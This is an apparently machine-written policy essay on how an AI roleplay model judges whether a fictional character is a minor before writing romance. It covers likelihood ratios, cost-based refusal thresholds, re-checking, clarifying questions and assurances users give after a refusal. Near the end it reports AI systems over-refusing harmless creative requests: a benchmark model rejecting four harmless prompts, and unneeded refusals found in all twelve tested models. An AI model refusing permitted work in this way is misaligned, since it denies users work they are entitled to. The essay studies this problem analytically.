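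This reasoning will treat small, soft-voiced or disabled adults as children if the likelihood ratios are chosen carelessly. Many adults are short or have round faces, so these details should have ratios close to 1. A guardian's signature is usually a sign of childhood, but some disabled adults have legal guardians. If the story has established that Mara is one of them, the signature is no longer much more likely if she is a minor, and it should hardly move the odds. Otherwise the model would deny disabled adults the love stories it writes for other adults. Whether a particular character is able to agree to a relationship is a fair question, but separate from how old she is.

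Students who are 18 but still in high school are harder to judge. Most American students in twelfth grade, the last year of high school, are 17 or 18, so the grade is no reason to doubt a character's stated age of 18. But if the story gives no age, a twelfth-grader is about as likely to be 17 as 18, so a model shouldn't write a romance involving that character. A company could reasonably go further and rule out romance for all high-school students. This would exclude some stories about adults, but it would avoid relying on an age difference of a few months that readers can't see.

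### How much doubt is too much

A probability doesn't tell the model what to do until someone decides how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the chance that Mara is a minor, C the cost of continuing a romance if she is one, and S the cost of stopping it if she is an adult. If correct decisions cost nothing, continuing has an expected cost of p × C and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × S. The model should stop when continuing costs at least as much, which happens when

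p ≥ S / (S + C).

If wrongly continuing is 19 times as bad as wrongly stopping, the model should stop once the chance that the character is a minor passes 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. The model passes this threshold at the tenth-grade class, where the chance reaches 7.0%, if it judges the details together, but never passes it if it judges them one at a time.

The model stops even though Mara is 93% likely to be an adult, because wrongly continuing would be much worse than wrongly stopping. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more than refusing a legitimate one. Out of 100 stories with a 7.0% chance that the character is a minor, the model would interrupt 93 about adults to catch 7 about minors, so the interruption should be mild.

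The ratio of 19 to 1 is a moral judgment, not a measurement. If wrongly continuing were only 9 times as bad as wrongly stopping, the threshold would be 10%, and the model would not stop the romance until the homeroom teacher was mentioned. At 99 times as bad, the threshold would be 1%, and the model would stop at the guardian's form. At 199 times, the threshold would be 0.5%, which was the starting probability that Mara was a minor. The model could then write no romance for her at all, even though the user had introduced her as 22 and she had only looked for a logbook.

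Even if romance about a minor is absolutely forbidden, and so never weighed against a user's disappointment, a model still needs a rule for characters whose age is uncertain. If the harm of a mistake were infinite, the threshold for refusing would be zero, and the model would have to refuse every love story, since no character is ever certain to be an adult. A company that accepts any romance in fiction has therefore accepted some threshold above zero, whether or not it has written one down. Treating refusals as harmless would also lead the model to refuse every love story, because the threshold is zero when S is zero.

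*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) sensibly recommends one fixed threshold when we know how harmful each kind of error is, and measures that cover a range of thresholds when we don't. For Mara, any threshold between 1% and 10% gives the same answer after turn 88, even when the two school details count as one. The answer at turn 85 is less secure, since a threshold of 8% would let the romance continue for three more turns.

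### A rule without probabilities

A company could instead tell its model to end romantic content at any clear sign that a character is a minor, without calculating probabilities. In Mara's story, this rule would probably stop a romance at the tenth-grade class, the same point as the 5% threshold.

The simpler rule has several advantages. A language model doesn't have a table of likelihood ratios, and if asked for a probability it may just produce a number that sounds reasonable. In Lee's test with exam answers, most models' stated confidence didn't predict whether they were right. Users can also understand the rule without knowing mathematics, and it leaves less to argue about than a claim that the chance is 4% rather than 6%.

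The rule's weakness is the word "clear", which implies a threshold but doesn't state it. The rule doesn't settle whether "her tenth-grade class" counts, and it ignores weak cues however many there are. Five unrelated details, each only twice as likely to appear if the character is a minor, would multiply the odds that she is one by 32 and bring the probability to 13.9%. Such details often overlap, so the true figure would usually be lower, but it could still be well above 5%.

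The best version is probably the simple rule with two additions. Several independent weak cues should count as a clear sign, and a plain explanation within the story should be able to remove a clear sign. The model can apply this rule without calculating anything. The people who write the rule can still use the arithmetic to choose which cases to test and to avoid counting one fact twice.

### Lessons from early risk detection

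Researchers who try to detect grooming or depression from people's messages face a similar choice between acting early and waiting for better evidence. In *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021) built a system that classifies the latest 50 messages of a chat each time a new message arrives. It raises a warning only if enough of the last ten classifications were positive. Raising the required number, which they call "skepticism", produced fewer false alarms, but the system missed more grooming and gave its warnings later. Vogt and colleagues consider the right setting an ethical choice that depends on where a company uses the system.

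The system never declares a chat safe while more messages may come. Otherwise someone could begin with a long harmless conversation and wait for the monitoring to stop. Likewise, if Mara has seemed to be an adult for sixty turns, the model should still be able to change its judgment based on later turns.

Later work suggests that waiting a little longer can make warnings much more accurate. An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, trained a grooming detector in two ways. One version received the same penalty for any mistake. The other was penalized more for early false alarms than for late ones, and it learned to wait. Of the second version's warnings, 47.5% were correct, compared with 15.8% for the first, and it still caught 98.3% of grooming, compared with 100%. Its speed score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.569, down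 from 0.785.

The improvement over the 2021 system looks even larger, from 4.7% to 47.5%. But these figures count a warning as wrong if it comes before anything risky has happened, even in a chat that later turns into grooming. By the ordinary measure, which counts any warning in a grooming chat as correct, the rise was from 21.5% to 54.8%. That means about 250 false alarms for the older system and 56 for the newer one, among 11,733 ordinary chats. Those chats averaged only 36 messages, compared with about 2,000 for the grooming chats, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms in long, innocent conversations like most roleplays.

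*Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) makes the related point that a false alarm based on very little evidence may be worse than one raised later about a person who already shows ambiguous signs. That is a reason not to interrupt a roleplay at the guardian's form just to catch a problem early.

These tasks also assign numerical penalties to mistakes. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (2026) describes a competition to detect depression from online discussions, in which the penalty is 1.0 for missing a case and 0.1296 for a false alarm. A miss is therefore about 7.7 times as bad, and if there were no penalty for delay, the formula above would give a threshold of 11.5%. The competition does penalize delay, but the penalty is close to zero until about the 45th round of messages and then rises steeply.

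A real child may be in danger while a grooming detector gathers evidence, but waiting does no harm in a roleplay while Mara and Anselm search for a logbook. The model can leave her age unsettled for hundreds of turns, as long as it settles the question before writing any romance. It can also resume a romance it has paused once the story clears up the doubt, whereas an alert in the depression task is final. Both differences are reasons for the model to be patient during the adventure and strict when romance begins.

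### When to check again

Checking on every turn of a roleplay increases the chance of a false alarm, though it seems safest and is what the grooming detectors do. Suppose each check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly concluding that an adult character is a minor, and the errors are independent. Over 500 turns, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Real errors would not be fully independent, since the model mostly rereads the same evidence. But if nothing new has happened between turns 70 and 71, a change in the model's answer is just noise.

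On every turn, the model can run a lighter check, looking only for anything about a character's age in the latest messages, including its own. If it finds something, it should reconsider all the evidence, not just the new line. In Mara's story, this would happen on turns 65, 85 and 88. If a romance is already under way, the model has to run the check before it writes the next romantic line.

The model should also do a full check before any romantic turn, even if no new cue has appeared for a while, because a mistake about age becomes serious at that point. The full check also catches cues that the lighter check missed. For example, a passing remark about a form can look irrelevant in an adventure but matter once the story becomes romantic.

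The other natural time to check is when the program makes a summary. While it still has the original turns, it should confirm that every stated age and unexplained cue appears in either the summary or the age record.

### Choosing a response

The mildest response is to continue the story without starting a romance, and this is often enough. The model doesn't have to announce its doubts about Mara's age.

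If the user moves toward a romance while the character's age is unclear, the model should ask how old she is. Asking does much less harm than refusing, so it needs less evidence. If a question does a fifth as much harm as wrongly stopping, and the answer usually settles the matter, the model should ask once the probability that she is a minor reaches 0.2 / (0.2 + 19), or about 1%. The guardian's form alone would then justify a question, but not a refusal.

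If the model asks "Mara is an adult, right?", the user can tell which answer will allow the scene. "Does Mara attend the tenth-grade class or teach it?" is better because it asks about the story and favors neither answer. Ideally, the model should ask when the class first appears and no romance depends on the reply. Anthropic tells Claude to ask at most one question per response and to try to address an ambiguous request before asking for clarification. In a roleplay, the model can write the next stage of the search, then ask a short question.

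The model should ask the user outside the story, because an answer Mara gives in character may be invented. Stepping out of the fiction breaks the mood, but a line in brackets or a separate paragraph is usually enough to mark the change, and the story can resume right away.

If the evidence remains strong or the user doesn't answer, the model should decline to write the romance and say so. Changing the subject works once or twice, but a user who keeps asking deserves to know that the model won't write the scene. The model can say in one sentence that it won't write romance for a character who may be under 18, then offer to continue the search.

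Research on refusals supports this kind of partial answer, with some reservations. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated a chatbot's replies to requests with harmless or harmful motives. Replies that gave general information but left out the actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reviews other studies that found brief denials more frustrating than denials that inform or redirect the user.

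However, Zheng and colleagues didn't test child safety. Their "partial compliance" responses were also deliberately vague, with no mention that anything was left out, which makes them hard to recommend for a model that is supposed to be honest. Participants liked full compliance best, even when the request had a harmful motive. User preferences can therefore help a company decide how to decline a romance, but not whether to decline it.

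A refusal also has to last. Mishra and colleagues recommend starting with a warning and a request for clarification, then adding friction and stricter handling, and ending the session only if the risk persists. They also suggest requiring a sustained period of low risk before clearing a flag. For Mara, even a long low-risk period shouldn't be enough, because the tenth-grade class would still be unexplained. Meanwhile, the model can stay friendly and willing to do everything else.

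### Assurances that come after a refusal

Suppose the model declines the romance on turn 90 and the user replies that Mara is an adult. The more likely the user would be to say this even if it were false, the less weight the model should give it.

Counting the school details once left odds of 24 to 199, or a 10.8% chance, that Mara is a minor. In this example, 90% of users whose character really is an adult would say so at this point. Perhaps 60% of users who want the romance and have been writing a schoolgirl would say the same, because they can see that the model needs that assurance. The assurance is therefore only 1.5 times as likely if Mara is an adult, and it lowers the chance that she is a minor to 7.4%, which is still above the threshold.

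Suppose the model had asked on turn 85, when nobody had mentioned romance. Users with an adult character would still confirm it 90% of the time, but users writing about a schoolgirl would have little reason to lie, and perhaps only 9% would call her an adult. The confirmation would then be ten times as likely if she is an adult, and the chance that she is a minor would fall to 1.2%. The best reason to ask early is that an answer is weaker evidence when the user has a motive to give it.

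A model should not ignore late assurances completely. An honest user can only answer once the question comes up, and corrections are a normal part of writing together. A specific explanation is also stronger evidence than a stated age alone, because it can account for the cues. If Mara is a trainee teacher who leads the tenth-grade class, and the homeroom teacher is her supervisor, both school details make sense for an adult. That leaves only the guardian's form, which by itself gives 1.5%.

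A user can invent such an explanation too, so the model should check it against what the story already contained. An opening message that gives Mara's age as 22, or a scene on turn 40 in which she prepares a lesson, is much better evidence than anything written after the refusal, because the user had no refusal to get around yet. If the model no longer has those turns, the program can look for them in the stored chat. The story also has to stay consistent afterward, so the explanation fails if the user says that Mara teaches the class and then writes her as a pupil again.

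A user may change the facts instead of explaining them, by saying "Fine, she's 22 now" or by jumping ahead several years in the next message. Authors often do this, and in an adventure the model should accept it. But when the change comes right after a refusal and only restarts the same scene, the model should keep declining, because the new number doesn't change how the story has presented Mara for the last several turns. An honest user can still write the romance by starting another story with a character who is clearly an adult throughout, though this takes some effort.

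If a minor using Claude shows an intent to sexualize themselves, Anthropic requires Claude to keep refusing anything that could help, even if the user later describes the request as innocent. That rule is stricter than fiction needs, because a mistake with a real minor could harm an actual child. In its rules on weapons, Anthropic also says that an emotional appeal should not reverse a correct refusal, and this principle applies well to fiction. A user who is upset that the story has stopped may be sincere, but being upset isn't evidence about Mara's age.

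### Ordinary fiction and the cost of refusing too much

This caution applies to romantic and sexual content, but current systems also refuse some harmless creative requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, found that Claude Fable 5 repeatedly refused four harmless prompts after classifying them as cybersecurity violations. An OpenAI image model refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Neither example involves a character's age, but in both, a filter reacted to a theme instead of to what the user wanted.

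Age can set off the same reaction. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models a large set of requests in which two reasonable values conflict. One asks for an exciting story about two 14-year-old friends who shoplift gadgets, with no moral lesson. The request may raise concerns about glamorizing theft, but it involves no romance, so the rule on minors is no reason to refuse it. The researchers found unnecessary refusals in all twelve models. They also had three models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's written rules, and each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time. Clearer wording would help, but models will still respond differently to some borderline stories.

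Coming-of-age fiction raises a harder objection, because the characters' ages aren't in doubt. Two 15-year-olds in a school orchestra may develop a crush. A model that never writes romance involving minors can describe their friendship, their rivalry over a solo and the disastrous concert, but it has to leave out the crush, however well it estimates age. This restriction is easier to defend in a roleplay than in a finished story, since the user speaks as one of the characters and each reply gives the user a chance to take the romance further. A company could allow an innocent crush in a short story with less risk, but it would still have to set a limit and enforce it.

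Survivors of abuse may also want to write about what happened to them as children, and a model that responds with suspicion could hurt someone it should be helping. It can write about the adult who remembers, the friend who finally believes her, or the day in court, and it can acknowledge that the abuse took place without depicting it. If a survivor needs to depict the abuse itself, the model should kindly explain that they will have to write that part alone, and that this is a limit on what it writes, not a judgment of them.
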